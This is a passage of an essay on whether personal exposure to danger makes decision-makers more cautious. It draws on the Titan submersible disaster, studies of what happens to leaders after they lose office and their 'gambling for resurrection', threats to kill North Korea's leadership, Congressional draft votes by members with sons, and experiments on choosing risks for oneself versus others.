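On 15 July 2022, after the second hull had already been to the Titanic several times, people inside it heard a loud bang as it neared the surface. The crew of a small boat above heard it too, and OceanGate told them that the hull had shifted in its frame. Rush looked at the readings and told his engineering director, "Let's dive again and see what happens." Nobody removed the lining to inspect the inside of the hull.

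The strain gauges, which measured how much the hull deformed, gave a second warning. In a sound hull, strain rises in proportion to depth. The NTSB plotted strain against depth and got a straight line for every dive it had checked up to and including the dive with the bang. On the next three dives, some gauges gave a curve near the surface and a straight line further down. One would expect this if layers of the hull had separated, since they would move differently until the pressure was high enough to make them move together again. OceanGate had the same data but plotted strain and depth against the time of day, which hid the change.

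Even without that analysis, Rush should have recognised a warning that met his own test for danger. He had often said that if the hull made noises after a quiet period, the sensors would give ample notice of danger. The dive log recorded that the hull went quiet in 2021 and became noisy again in 2022, but he carried on.

OceanGate then left the Titan uncovered in a Newfoundland car park for about seven months, through repeated freezing and thawing. It didn't reply to an offer to wrap the submersible for C$1,750. The last engineering director wanted to bring it home and inspect the inside, but heard that the company couldn't afford the shipping. He left in early 2023, and Rush didn't replace him. To save money, OceanGate also hired a support ship that had to tow the Titan almost 3,000 nautical miles through the open Atlantic that season.

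The dive on 18 June was the first of the year to go deeper than 10 metres. The Titan's last message, sent about seven seconds before the hull collapsed, was routine and about dropping weights to slow its descent. Investigators couldn't recover that day's sensor data, so nobody knows what the display showed.

### What the investigators found

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was OceanGate's inadequate engineering, which left the company not knowing how strong the hull was or how long it would last. It thought the bang in 2022 was probably a delamination, and that something else damaged the hull further before the last dive, perhaps freezing or towing. It also blamed weak regulation and the company's flawed analysis of the sensor data. Canadian investigators put more weight on damage building up with each dive. The U.S. Coast Guard could not decide between a failure of the carbon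 fibre near the front and a failure of the glued joint there.

The Coast Guard's inquiry was much harsher about Rush. It called the workplace toxic because he used firings and threats of firing to discourage people from raising safety concerns. If he had lived, the investigators would have recommended that prosecutors consider a case against him over the other four deaths.

Staff disagreed about the company's attitude to safety. The operations manager told the NTSB that Rush "preached" safety a lot, and employees on the last expedition described it as a priority. Former employees said that Rush ignored warnings about the design. Both accounts may be right, because the people who stayed were talking mainly about everyday accidents, and thought the small boats were the biggest hazard. OceanGate also learned from a danger it could see, but the split in the hull stayed hidden until it was too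 late. In 2021 the company was fastening the front dome with only four of its 18 bolts to save time. After the dome fell off on deck with customers inside, the company used all 18.

### Why Rush kept diving

Rush both authorised the dives and piloted the submersible. Coast Guard investigators wrote that he "exerted full control over every facet" of the company's operations and engineering decisions, as quoted in Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report*. He also had almost complete control over the risk, since no rival would have taken those customers down if he had refused. Neither orders from others nor a lack of power to prevent the risk can explain his actions.

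Money partly explains why Rush kept diving. Several backers advanced OceanGate money in 2022 and 2023, and Rush put in the most, $1.85 million. The company also asked employees to go without pay for a time, and customers had been waiting for years. One customer who took part in a failed dive on 12 June 2023 remembered Rush saying, "I'm going to get a dive in, even if it kills me." People say this sort of thing when they are frustrated, so it is poor evidence that he expected to die. He would hardly have climbed into the hull to save his company if he had thought it was likely to implode. But lack of money also prevented the inspection that might have changed his mind, and he had a strong incentive not to inspect the hull because a bad result could have finished the business.

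He must therefore have believed that the risk was small, and overconfidence seems the best explanation. He rejected specific objections from people with relevant experience, including his own chief pilot, Lochridge, who would have shared the danger and wanted more tests. Nissen said Rush "wouldn't hire anybody that disagreed with him", and by 2023 the most senior engineer left was a software engineer. Each departure left fewer people who could correct his estimate of the risk.

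The Titan's successful dives probably reassured Rush as well. The second hull reached the Titanic 13 times, but those dives were little better evidence of safety than Slotin's dozen assemblies had been. A submersible with a 1 in 20 chance of imploding on each dive would complete 13 dives about half the time.

That figure also assumes that the risk stays the same. A hull that weakens with use can be more dangerous after 13 successful dives than after one, because the dives that seem to prove its strength also wear it out. "Let's dive again and see what happens" was a test of a kind, and the hull passed it twice at full depth in the following week. Those dives showed that the hull was strong enough in July 2022, but they were little evidence that it would still be strong enough the following June, after a winter outdoors and weeks of towing.

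### Whether his presence reassured anyone

There is little evidence that having the chief executive at the controls reassured customers, although OceanGate did advertise Rush's solo dive as proof that the hull worked. The U.S. Coast Guard says Rush gave passengers a false sense of safety by exaggerating the safety margins and the number of test dives, and by misleading them about the testing. Some of the staff were not reassured. Nissen told investigators that he wouldn't dive in the first Titan, which he had designed, because he didn't trust the operations crew. A contractor who was unhappy with Rush's explanation of the bang went home early.

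Like Nedelin's presence on the pad, Rush's willingness to dive was good evidence of safety only if he would have stayed out of a dangerous hull. By 2019 his staff had reason to doubt that he would, because he had wanted to take a cracked hull down again after a three-week repair. His customers didn't know about the crack, so they could reasonably have trusted his judgement more than his engineers did.

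### The designers nobody investigates

Rush's case disproves the claim that a person who would die in an accident will always take care to prevent it. It can't show how often exposure makes people more careful, because investigators only studied him after he had failed. Suppose 100 founders ride in their own submersibles and 100 stay ashore. Five of the first group and 20 of the second ignore serious warnings, and a fifth of those who ignore them have a fatal accident. There would be one inquiry into a founder who had been aboard and four into founders who hadn't. The report on the founder who was aboard would read much like the Titan reports, even though exposure had reduced recklessness by three quarters. The cases of Slotin and Nedelin have the same limitation, because both men are famous for the accidents that killed them.

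Comparing Titan with the submersibles that didn't fail can't settle the question either. In 2023, nine others could carry people below 4,000 metres, and their pilots were as exposed as Rush. But all nine had to meet the standards of a classification society or a navy, so there is no way to tell how much of their safety came from the pilots' fear and how much from outside checks.

In 2019, a pilot inspecting the Titan before a dive found a crack in the hull when he shone a torch into the three-quarter-inch gap between the hull and its lining. The details are on record because investigators reviewed OceanGate's history after five people died in the submersible's next hull.

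## Leaders who risk exile, prison or death

Stockton Rush could have stopped diving and, at worst, lost his company. A ruler who gives up a war or his office may lose his freedom or his life, because the people who take over often have reasons to imprison or kill him. He is personally exposed, as Rush was, but his danger comes from losing the war or his office, and continuing a dangerous policy may be his only hope of avoiding that.

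### How leaders leave office

Political scientists study these dangers with Archigos, a database of each country's leaders from 1875 to 2015. It records how each leader entered and left office and what happened to them afterwards (University of Rochester, *Leaders and Conflict*). Goemans, one of its compilers, analysed 2,130 leaders from 164 countries who were in power between 1919 and 2003 in *Which Way Out?* (2008). He called an exit regular if it followed the country's rules or conventions, as when a leader loses an election or retires. Irregular exits break those rules or conventions and usually involve force, as in a coup or a revolt. About 480 leaders left this way, including 43 removed by foreign forces.

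About 8 percent of the leaders who left office by regular means suffered exile, prison or death within a year. The figure was 80 percent among those who left by irregular means, of whom 41 percent went into exile, 22 percent to prison and 18 percent died.

Half of the 80 percent is exile, which can be comfortable. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera and Idi Amin of Uganda to a villa in Saudi Arabia. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, calls this kind of exile a "golden parachute", while Goemans counts it as a punishment. Prison and death alone come to 40 percent. Part of the link between irregular removal and punishment also follows from the definitions, since an assassination counts as both.

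Goemans counted only punishments within a year of a leader's losing office, to avoid including punishments for things the leader did after leaving. This limit excludes punishments that come later. Charles Taylor of Liberia gave up power in 2003 in return for supposedly safe exile in Nigeria, but Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and a court later sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

Even with these reservations, the gap between the two kinds of exit is very large, so a leader has good reason to care about how he loses office as well as whether he does.

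### Gambling for resurrection

Suppose a leader is losing a war and can settle now on poor terms. If he settles, his country would lose 20 units. He would also lose office and his successors would imprison him, which he counts as a personal loss of 100. If he fights on, he has a 10 percent chance of winning and keeping his office, with no further loss to anyone. Otherwise the country suffers a total defeat, a loss of 100, and he still goes to prison.

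Fighting on has an expected loss of 90 for both the country and the leader, but settling has a loss of 20 for the country and 100 for the leader. If he cares only about himself, he fights on, and he would do so even if the chance of winning were 1 percent. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, which means choosing a riskier course because defeat would be personally ruinous and only an unlikely success offers escape.

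The leader in this example is badly exposed, but he would go to prison after a small defeat as surely as after a large one, so fear of prison gives him no reason to prefer the small one. Concern for his country could stop him from fighting on. If he gives its losses a weight w relative to his own, his total loss is 100 + 20w if he settles and 90 + 90w if he fights on, so he settles only if w is more than one seventh. A safe retirement would work better. If it cut his personal loss after a settlement from 100 to 10, he would settle even if w were zero.

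The example assumes that nobody can punish a leader much more for a catastrophe than for a disappointment. In practice, worse outcomes do bring worse punishments, at least on average. According to the University of Rochester page, leaders who lose a war fare significantly worse after leaving office than leaders who never fought one. The gamble therefore makes sense mainly for leaders who would face ruin even after a modest defeat.

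### Germany in the First World War

Goemans argued in his book *War and Punishment* (2000) that the rulers of imperial Germany were in this position. A dictator can often survive a modest defeat by repressing his opponents, while a democratic leader may lose office over it but can expect to retire safely. Germany's system was between the two. All adult men could vote for its parliament, but the ministers answered to the Kaiser, and the government excluded much of the population from power without being able to silence it. Germany's rulers could expect an upheaval if they gained little from the war.

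By late 1916 Germany's leaders had good reason to doubt that they could win the First World War. They then took larger risks, though on the usual view of how wars end, leaders who learn that they are losing should ask for less. In January 1917 they decided to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning, knowing that this would probably bring the United States into the war. The head of the naval staff had promised that Britain would seek peace within five months, but the United States declared war in April and Britain fought on. In March 1918 General Erich Ludendorff staked the army on an offensive in France. Prince Max of Baden, who became chancellor that autumn, recalled that when he asked Ludendorff what would happen if it failed, Ludendorff replied that Germany would just have to perish.

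According to Goemans's later summary in *Which Way Out?*, the book found that the German and Russian leaders continued a war they knew they were losing because they were concerned about what would happen to them after they lost office. It also found that concern with simply staying in office could not explain why leaders fought for four years.

This account has trouble explaining why the British and French governments also rejected a compromise peace, since their leaders risked little more than losing office. Dan Reiter's *How Wars End* (2009) offers another explanation, that German leaders wanted a decisive victory because they did not trust their enemies to keep to a compromise. The gambles also looked better at the time than they do now. German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping in April 1917, well above the navy's target, and Russia's collapse that autumn freed dozens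 of German divisions for the Western Front. Germany's large war aims did not come from desperation either, since its chancellor had a list of annexations drafted in September 1914, when he expected to win quickly.

The Kaiser lived comfortably in the Netherlands until 1941, and Ludendorff fled to Sweden in disguise but was home within months. They could not have known this beforehand, so they may still have feared worse. By 1918 they had seen Russian revolutionaries arrest the tsar, but he fell two months after the submarine decision, so his fate can't help explain that decision. The German case is reasonably good evidence that the rulers thought their political order would not survive a disappointing peace. It is weaker evidence that they were afraid for themselves, because a loyal monarchist with no fear of prison might have gambled in the same way.

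### Starting a war to survive at home

Leaders can gamble by starting conflicts as well as by prolonging them. In 1978 Uganda's economy was collapsing and two of Amin's best regiments had rebelled. Surviving mutineers fled into Tanzania, and he sent troops after them. Milton Obote, the president he had overthrown, said the invasion was a desperate attempt to escape the consequences of Amin's plots against his own army. When the Tanzanians retook the area, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where there had been no fighting. Their commanders concluded that Amin's men had executed mutineers and left the bodies there to look like battle casualties.

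Decades of studies found only mixed support for an older theory that any unpopular leader might start a conflict to rally the public. Goemans thought this was because the studies did not distinguish between regular and irregular removal from office. When he estimated the two risks separately, leaders who started an international conflict had a lower risk of both, with a larger reduction for irregular removal. Leaders whose countries were attacked had no such reduction, though an attack ought to rally the public too. Losing a war greatly raised the risk of irregular removal but did not raise the risk of regular removal.

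His estimates show how the gamble might look to a leader who seized power irregularly in a mixed regime, neither a democracy nor a full autocracy, and who lasts five years.

| What the leader does in the first year | Estimated chance of irregular removal within five years |
|---|---|
| Stays at peace | 33% |
| Starts a crisis and wins | 19% |
| Starts a crisis and gets a draw | 21% |
| Starts a crisis and loses | 37% |
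| Starts a war and loses | 62% |

If a crisis could only be won or lost, starting one would lower this leader's risk unless the chance of losing was above 78 percent, since winning removes 14 percentage points of risk and losing adds only 4. If losing meant losing a war, the limit would fall to about 33 percent. A confrontation short of war therefore looks much safer for the leader than a war. However, these estimates may not show how starting a crisis would change a leader's risk, because leaders who start crises differ in other ways from leaders who don't. Goemans also warned that the estimated benefits of winning a war were very uncertain.

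Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans developed the wider theory in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011). They argue that a leader who expects a safe retirement has little to gain from a conflict and a lot to lose, since defeat could turn a regular exit into an irregular one. A leader who expects to be removed by force has much to gain, because victory may strengthen him and war sends potential plotters to the front. To test this, they combined Archigos with records of international crises and wars, and added case studies of Central America, where coups and invasions were common in the nineteenth century. As they predicted, a higher risk of regular removal was associated with less conflict, and a higher risk of forcible removal with more.

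Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, worked out what the same fears do to bargaining. Two leaders can divide what they are disputing or fight over it, and each cares about staying in office as well as about the dispute. In simplified form, the personal price of a concession is

fall in the chance of keeping office × (value of office + punishment for losing it)

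Suppose a concession lowers a leader's chance of keeping office by 30 percentage points, and office is worth 10 units to him. If he can retire safely, his expected loss from conceding is 3 units. If losing office would also bring a punishment as bad as losing another 90 units, his expected loss is 30, and he may prefer to fight for a better outcome. A punishment he would face whether or not he conceded would not have this effect, because conceding would not lower his chances. Debs and Goemans found that the model correctly predicted which kinds of non-democratic regime were more often involved in war. It could also explain why democracies rarely fight each other. War outcomes have relatively little effect on how long democratic leaders stay in office, and these leaders do fairly well afterward, so leaders on both sides risk relatively little by making concessions.

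Cause could run the other way in much of this evidence. Wars produce coups as well as the reverse, and a leader planning a war may frighten his generals into plotting. Poverty, bad neighbours and recent revolutions could also produce both wars and coups. In papers that preceded the book, Chiozza and Goemans tried to deal with this by estimating the two directions together. They found that leaders started conflicts when they were secure, and that a growing risk of conflict made them less secure, the opposite of what the older theory predicted. The book's distinction between safe and forcible removal is meant to reconcile that finding with cases like Amin's, but it depends on estimating what each leader thought would happen to him, which nobody can observe. Archigos records only what did happen, so leaders who judged the danger correctly and avoided it appear in the data as having had a safe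 exit.

### When exile is no longer safe

Amin's gamble failed. Tanzanian troops and Ugandan rebels marched on his capital in 1979, and he fled into exile without making a last stand. Muammar Gaddafi, the Libyan leader, was in a similar position in 2011, with rebels approaching and several countries offering him refuge, but he fought on until rebels killed him.

*The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric 2014) attributes the difference partly to international courts. A besieged ruler and his opponents may both want him to go, but he can't trust them to leave him alone once he has given up his army. Exile solves this problem as long as the host country protects him. But the host has little reason to withstand much pressure to give up a man who can no longer do anything for it. George W. Bush refused to meet Nigeria's president until Nigeria surrendered Taylor, which it then did.

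Krcmaric tested the idea using the 1998 London arrest of Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile. No foreign state had previously arrested a former leader for international crimes, so the arrest should have changed what other leaders expected. He classed leaders as culpable if agents of their state had deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians in a sustained campaign while they were in office. From 1960 to 1997, culpable leaders were about as likely as others to go into exile. After 1998 they were much less likely to, and civil wars lasted longer when they were in power. The published version, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), reports a roughly sixfold difference in the likelihood of exile.

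That figure is imprecise because few leaders go into exile in any year, and fewer of them are culpable. The coefficient in the 2014 version, −2.10 with a standard error of 0.85, means that culpable leaders' odds of exile were about eight times lower. The 95 percent interval runs from about 1.5 times to more than 40, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Bashar al-Assad, whose forces killed far more than 1,000 civilians, still fled Syria for Moscow in December 2024, perhaps because other governments can't easily pressure Russia.

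The threat of prosecution may also deter atrocities. In his 2015 dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric found that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before, though other changes in world politics could account for some of the difference. The two findings fit together because leaders can keep exile available by not committing atrocities. Once a leader has committed them, he can't undo it, and the threat of prosecution gives him a reason to stay in power.

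Personal penalties can therefore make leaders more cautious or less, depending on what is punished. Restraint is safer when leaders are punished for taking risks, but it becomes more dangerous if they are punished for losing or backing down. The harsher that punishment is, the more willing they are to take a gamble with a small chance of success to escape it. Khrushchev could retreat over Cuba partly because he could expect to survive it, and when his colleagues removed him in 1964, they gave him a pension. Leaders' choices also depend heavily on what they think losing would mean, and the same may be true of AI developers who dread a rival's victory.

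### Threats to kill the leadership

Governments have tried to deter foreign leaders by making them fear for their own lives. In July 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which told American planners to prepare more flexible nuclear options and to put more emphasis on military targets, including command posts. The directive was part of a policy of threatening whatever Soviet leaders were thought to value, which Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said included political and military control. Soviet leaders had built themselves deep bunkers around Moscow, and American planners intended to make sure the bunkers would not protect them.

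After North Korea's fifth nuclear test, in September 2016, South Korea announced a plan called Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, which would use missiles and special forces against the North's leadership. It accompanies a missile defence system and Kill Chain, a plan to destroy the North's missiles when they appear ready to launch. Shin Won-sik, a retired general who later became defence minister, told the *New York Times* in 2017 that the best deterrent, short of having nuclear weapons, was to make Kim Jong Un "fear for his life".

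In September 2022, North Korea's parliament responded with a law that gives Kim sole command of the nuclear forces. If an enemy attack endangers their command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", according to a plan settled in advance. It also permits nuclear use when an attack on the leadership, even a non-nuclear one, seems imminent. Outsiders don't know what "automatically" means in practice. It could mean that officers have standing orders to launch, rather than that a machine would do it.

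A nuclear threat to kill millions of a dictator's subjects may deter him less than a credible threat to kill him, if he cares little about their lives and expects to survive in a shelter. Iraq's conduct in the 1991 Gulf War offers some support for this. Before the war, James Baker, the American secretary of state, warned Iraq's foreign minister that the United States would aim to remove the regime if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Saddam Hussein had chemical weapons but did not use them in the war, and he stayed in power for another twelve years. He may have had other reasons, such as fear of nuclear retaliation or doubt that the weapons would help, so nobody can say how much Baker's warning influenced him.

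Baker's threat attached the penalty to an act that Saddam could avoid. The 2022 US *Nuclear Posture Review* takes the same approach to North Korea, warning that Kim's regime could not survive using a nuclear weapon. For the threat to work, Kim must also believe that he will live if he holds back. Suppose he thinks he has a 95 percent chance of dying if he fires first and a 5 percent chance if he doesn't. Holding back then improves his chance of survival by 90 percentage points. If a crisis persuades him that the Americans and South Koreans will attack him anyway, and his chance of dying if he holds back rises to 90 percent, holding back improves his chance of survival by only 5 points. He is in more danger but has less reason to be careful, much like Castro when he thought an American attack was 95 percent certain.

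South Korea's plans make this harder because they mix punishment with pre-emption. When South Korea announced the 2016 plan, a military source told the Yonhap news agency that it would destroy parts of Pyongyang as soon as the North showed signs of using a nuclear weapon. But an exercise, or a frightened leader dispersing missiles to protect them, could look like preparation for an attack. North Korea has few satellites and poor radar, so it could also misread South Korean missiles heading for an ordinary military target.

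Killing the leadership could also remove the people able to stop a war. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, argued in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981) that attacks on command centres would make it even harder to keep a nuclear war limited. A leader who expects such an attack can prepare by giving others permission to fire without him. Iraqi officials told United Nations inspectors after the Gulf War that Saddam had done this with his chemical and biological missiles, in case a nuclear attack destroyed Baghdad. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders to its missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders. It went on duty in 1985, with officers in a bunker making the final decision. The Soviet Union had begun work on it in the 1970s, before Directive 59, because it feared such a policy.

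Arrangements like these may also make early use less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, defended it by arguing that leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait when a warning was doubtful. By the same reasoning, the North Korean law may reduce Kim's need to fire first, since killing him would not protect his enemies from retaliation. It may also deter an attack on him. But an accident, or a conventional strike that cuts his communications, could set off nuclear weapons when he would have preferred to wait. Which effect is larger depends on how reliable the system is and whether an officer can refuse to launch, both of which North Korea keeps secret.

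Both sides have kept up their threats since. North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution in 2023 and the next year rehearsed what it calls its "nuclear trigger", a system for ordering a nuclear counter-attack. South Korea set up a strategic command in October 2024 to run its three plans. Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025, wanted better relations with the North but kept the plans. That October his defence minister said the army would start deploying the Hyunmoo-5, a missile with an eight-tonne warhead for destroying bunkers, by the end of the year.

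Two American operations in early 2026 made attacks on leaders look more likely. In January, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York for trial. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Neither Venezuela nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Scholars whom Krcmaric cites had already argued that Kim's father learned from the fall of other leaders without nuclear weapons never to give up his own. Iran's forces kept retaliating after Khamenei's death, firing missiles at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf.

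## Comparisons between deciders who bear a risk and deciders who do not

Nobody can say how Kim Jong Un would behave if South Korean missiles did not threaten him, or what Slotin, Nedelin or Rush would have done from a safe distance.

To test whether exposure to a risk makes people more cautious, researchers can compare exposed deciders, including those who never came to harm, with people who face the same choice without the danger. If the exposed group chooses the dangerous course less often, and the groups are otherwise alike, exposure is the likely reason. Similar groups are hard to find, because people who accept dangerous positions may mind danger less, as the chief executives with pilot licences seem to. The most convincing studies therefore use cases in which chance or a change in the law determined who bore the risk.

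### Members of Congress with sons and with daughters

In April 1917, while the US House of Representatives was debating a draft for the First World War, Hubert Stephens of Mississippi proposed an amendment to make members of Congress liable to it. Frank Clark of Florida supported him, saying it would be cowardly to send young boys to fight "while our precious hides are exempt". The House rejected the amendment by 130 votes to 86.

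The members were exempt from the draft, but many had sons who were not. In *No Kin In The Game* (2017, revised 2023), McGuirk, Hilger and Miller compared the votes of members with draft-age sons to those of members with draft-age daughters. A child's sex is a matter of chance, so the two groups should otherwise vote alike. Raising daughters may itself change a politician's views, so they compared members with the same number of children and of sons.

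McGuirk and colleagues found 248 roll calls on conscription in the House and Senate between 1917 and 1974, covering the two world wars, Korea and Vietnam. For 140 of these they could work out which side favoured the draft, often from newspaper reports of the time. The answer was not always obvious. In 1917, for example, isolationists backed an amendment that would have let the president conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered, because the original bill made no call for volunteers first. They analysed 37 votes on the age limits separately, which left 103 for the main comparison. They traced the families of 2,287 members through census records, obituaries and official biographies.

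Members with a draft-age son voted for conscription 56 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for members who had only draft-age daughters. After statistical adjustments, the difference was between 7 and 11 percentage points. The lower figures come from comparing members on the same roll call, which is a fairer test, but they are imprecise. The estimate of 7.6 points has a standard error of 3.7, so the true difference could be close to zero or as large as 15.

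The comparison may understate the effect, because a daughter's husband could be drafted too. McGuirk and colleagues therefore looked at members with one son close to the upper age limit for the draft. Support for conscription was 18.8 points higher among those whose sons were just too old than among those whose sons were just young enough. There was no similar difference among members with an only daughter.

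They also followed the same members over time. A year after a member's youngest son became too old, the member was between 12 and 13 points more likely to support conscription than a year before. The members seem to have been protecting their own sons. If having a son at risk had taught them what a draft does to families and led them to oppose it on principle, they would presumably still have opposed it a year later, when other people's sons were in as much danger as before.

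The effect was about as large as that of having a president from one's own party, which raised support for the draft by 11 points. This is surprising because the danger to any one son was fairly small. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man registered for the draft had about a 0.2 percent chance of dying in battle, and a politician's son could often find a safer post. A single member's vote also rarely decided a roll call. Under the rule for going ahead, such a low risk and so little control over the result should have made exposure almost irrelevant. One possible explanation is that voting no had few consequences for a member, so even a weak reason could be enough to decide the vote. Members may also have found it unbearable to vote for sending their own sons, whether or not their vote affected the result.

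The study still provides only limited evidence about how deciders respond to danger to themselves. The risk fell on members' sons, and a parent may fear more for a son than for himself. Most of the votes were about who would fight in a war already under way, so a member could vote to keep his son at home and still want the war to continue with volunteers. On votes unrelated to the draft, members with draft-age sons sided with well-known hawks as often as other members did. Even on the draft, a difference of 7 to 11 points means that roughly nine in ten votes stayed the same.

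A small shift can still change the outcome of a close vote. Of the 103 roll calls, 88 went in favour of conscription, and McGuirk and colleagues calculate that 30 of those would have gone the other way if every member had had a draft-age son. Those 30 include the Senate's refusals to end the draft in 1970 and to withdraw from Southeast Asia in 1971. The calculation assumes that neither the bills nor members' expectations would have changed. Only 19 of the 88 votes had margins smaller than 7.6 points, so the estimate of 30 may be too high.

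It is also unclear whether the members with draft-age sons were more careful. If the country needed a large army to defend itself, voting against the draft to protect one son could have put everyone else at greater risk. In the First World War, when the draft was popular, these members were less likely to win re-election.

In December 1969, the US government drew birth dates at random to decide the order in which young men would be drafted for Vietnam. McGuirk and colleagues cite two studies of this lottery, by Daniel Bergan (2009) and by Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker (2011), which found that men with more exposure to the draft were much less supportive of the war. The men's own lives were at risk, but they were giving opinions in surveys, which is different from deciding whether to fight a war.

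### Leaders who have seen combat

Members of Congress became less cautious once their sons were safe, but the effect of experiencing danger directly might last longer. Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, added the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state to the Archigos database of leaders. The leaders most likely to start wars and smaller armed disputes between 1875 and 2004 were former rebels and those who had served in the military without seeing combat.

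In the University of Pennsylvania's *Political Science Prof at Penn Explores ‘Why Leaders Fight’*, Horowitz gave Kaiser Wilhelm II and Saddam Hussein as examples of leaders with military training but no combat experience. He suggested that such leaders had absorbed the attractive side of military life "without facing the risk of death". If he is right, combat either removes a confidence that training creates or prevents it from forming.

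Former rebels don't fit this explanation, because they have usually risked their lives yet are among the most warlike leaders. According to the blog of Cambridge University Press, which published *Why Leaders Fight*, the book that grew out of this research, rebelling is a gamble that usually fails, so the people who take it are bold to begin with, and those who gain power have learned that boldness can succeed. Surviving a danger can therefore teach someone that the risk was worth taking, as it may have taught Alvin Graves after Slotin's accident.

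Whether these leaders fought depended on their country and generation rather than random assignment. A country that has just been through a major war may be reluctant to start another under any leader. Individual exceptions are also easy to find. Jimmy Carter, for example, served in American submarines without seeing combat and started no wars.

Even if the finding is sound, it concerns past danger. A president who fought at 20 is no more likely to die in his next war than one who worked in an office at that age. Combat may make the suffering war causes more vivid to him, or make him care more about the soldiers he would send. Either would restrain him without putting him at greater personal risk.

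Research on people outside government gives conflicting results. Veterans who had been through more combat held less hawkish views on foreign policy, according to PsyPost's *The more combat experiences that veterans endure the less hawkish their foreign policy positions are*. The researcher, Endicott, could not tell whether those who reported "witnessing" combat had been there or had only heard about it. The pattern is reversed among leaders of militant groups. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that groups whose leaders had combat experience carried out more than twice as many terrorist attacks as a statistical model otherwise predicts, and killed more than three times as many people. Leaders with military training were associated with fewer deaths. Combat teaches people how to fight as well as exposing them to danger, and a militant group that wants to fight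 may choose a veteran as its leader for that reason.

### Choosing for oneself and for someone else

In the laboratory, experimenters can randomly assign who bears a risk. Typically, they ask some participants to choose between a safe and a risky option for themselves, and others to choose for a friend or a stranger. If exposure makes people more cautious, those choosing for themselves should take less risk.

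On average, bearing a risk does not make deciders more cautious. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found almost no average difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others, though results varied widely between subjects. In the table, a positive number means that people took more risk for others than for themselves.

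| Kind of choice | Number of studies | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49 | +0.01 |
| Medical | 11 | −0.30 |
| Personal relationships | 8 | +0.57 |
| Financial | 31 | +0.04 |

The usual argument is that people are more cautious when they bear the risk themselves, so they should take more risks for others than for themselves in every kind of choice. Only choices about relationships, such as whether to ask someone out, clearly show this pattern, and the studies of those choices all used or adapted the same set of scenarios. In medical choices, people were more cautious with others' health than with their own.

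Batteux and colleagues think social expectations may explain the pattern. People deciding for someone else may choose what others would approve of, which means taking risks in romance and being careful about health. This theory also predicts caution when a friend could be physically hurt. Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) tested this prediction in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, using scenarios about physical safety, and participants chose more safely for a friend than for themselves. Their experiment is among the closest of these to the cases of Slotin and Rush, and its result is the opposite of what the ordinary argument predicts.

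Other reviews disagree about the overall average. Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, in *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), found that people took slightly more risk for others, by 0.10 standard deviations. An earlier review by Pavel Atanasov, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found slightly more caution for others, with a difference of 0.15. That difference rose to 0.33 when the choice could lead to a loss and disappeared when people could only gain.

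The reviews conflict less than these averages suggest. An average across studies of dating, cancer treatment and lotteries depends heavily on how many of each kind a reviewer includes. Disasters are losses, and Batteux and colleagues agree with Atanasov that people choosing between losses are more careful for others than for themselves.

The most recent evidence suggests that even these differences may be hard to find among professionals. In *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, Mayiwar (2025) ran four experiments with 1,337 people in Norway and published the analysis plan in advance. Financial advisers chose between pension investments for themselves or for a client. Managers in local government and at a hospital faced hypothetical layoffs that threatened their own jobs or a colleague's, and a general group of employees faced a salary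 negotiation. Mayiwar found no consistent difference between the choices people made for themselves and those they made for others.

The result is strong evidence against large effects. In similar high-stakes scenarios, Polman and Wu found that people were more cautious when deciding for others, by 0.66 to 0.78, and Mayiwar should easily have detected differences that large. But each of the first three experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 0.36 or more, so each could easily have missed an effect the size of the one Batteux and colleagues found in medicine.

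Having to answer for a decision may make people more cautious even when they do not bear the risk themselves. In an investment experiment that Batteux and colleagues describe, participants took more risk with other people's money than with their own, but the difference disappeared when the experimenters held them accountable. Accountability is probably one reason people are careful with others' health, since a doctor or parent who makes a bad choice for someone else can expect blame.

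### Doctors as patients

*Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves* (2011), by Peter Ubel, Andrea Angott and Brian Zikmund-Fisher, presented American primary care doctors with a treatment choice in which death was one of the outcomes. Some doctors were asked to imagine that they were the patient, and others to recommend a treatment to a patient.

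In one scenario reported in The Hospitalist's *Physicians Would Choose Different Treatments for Themselves, Patients*, 242 doctors considered two operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80 percent of patients without complications. With the first, 16 percent died and 4 percent survived with a lasting or unpleasant complication, such as a colostomy. With the second, the other 20 percent died. The second operation makes sense only for somebody who would rather die than live with the complication, yet 37.8 percent of the doctors chose it for themselves and 24.5 percent recommended it to a patient.

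In the other scenario, 698 doctors considered a treatment for a new strain of bird flu. Without treatment, 10 percent of infected people would die. With it, 6 percent would die, including those killed by the treatment, and 4 percent would be permanently paralysed, usually in the legs. When choosing for themselves, 62.9 percent of doctors refused the treatment, compared with 48.5 percent who recommended that a patient refuse it.

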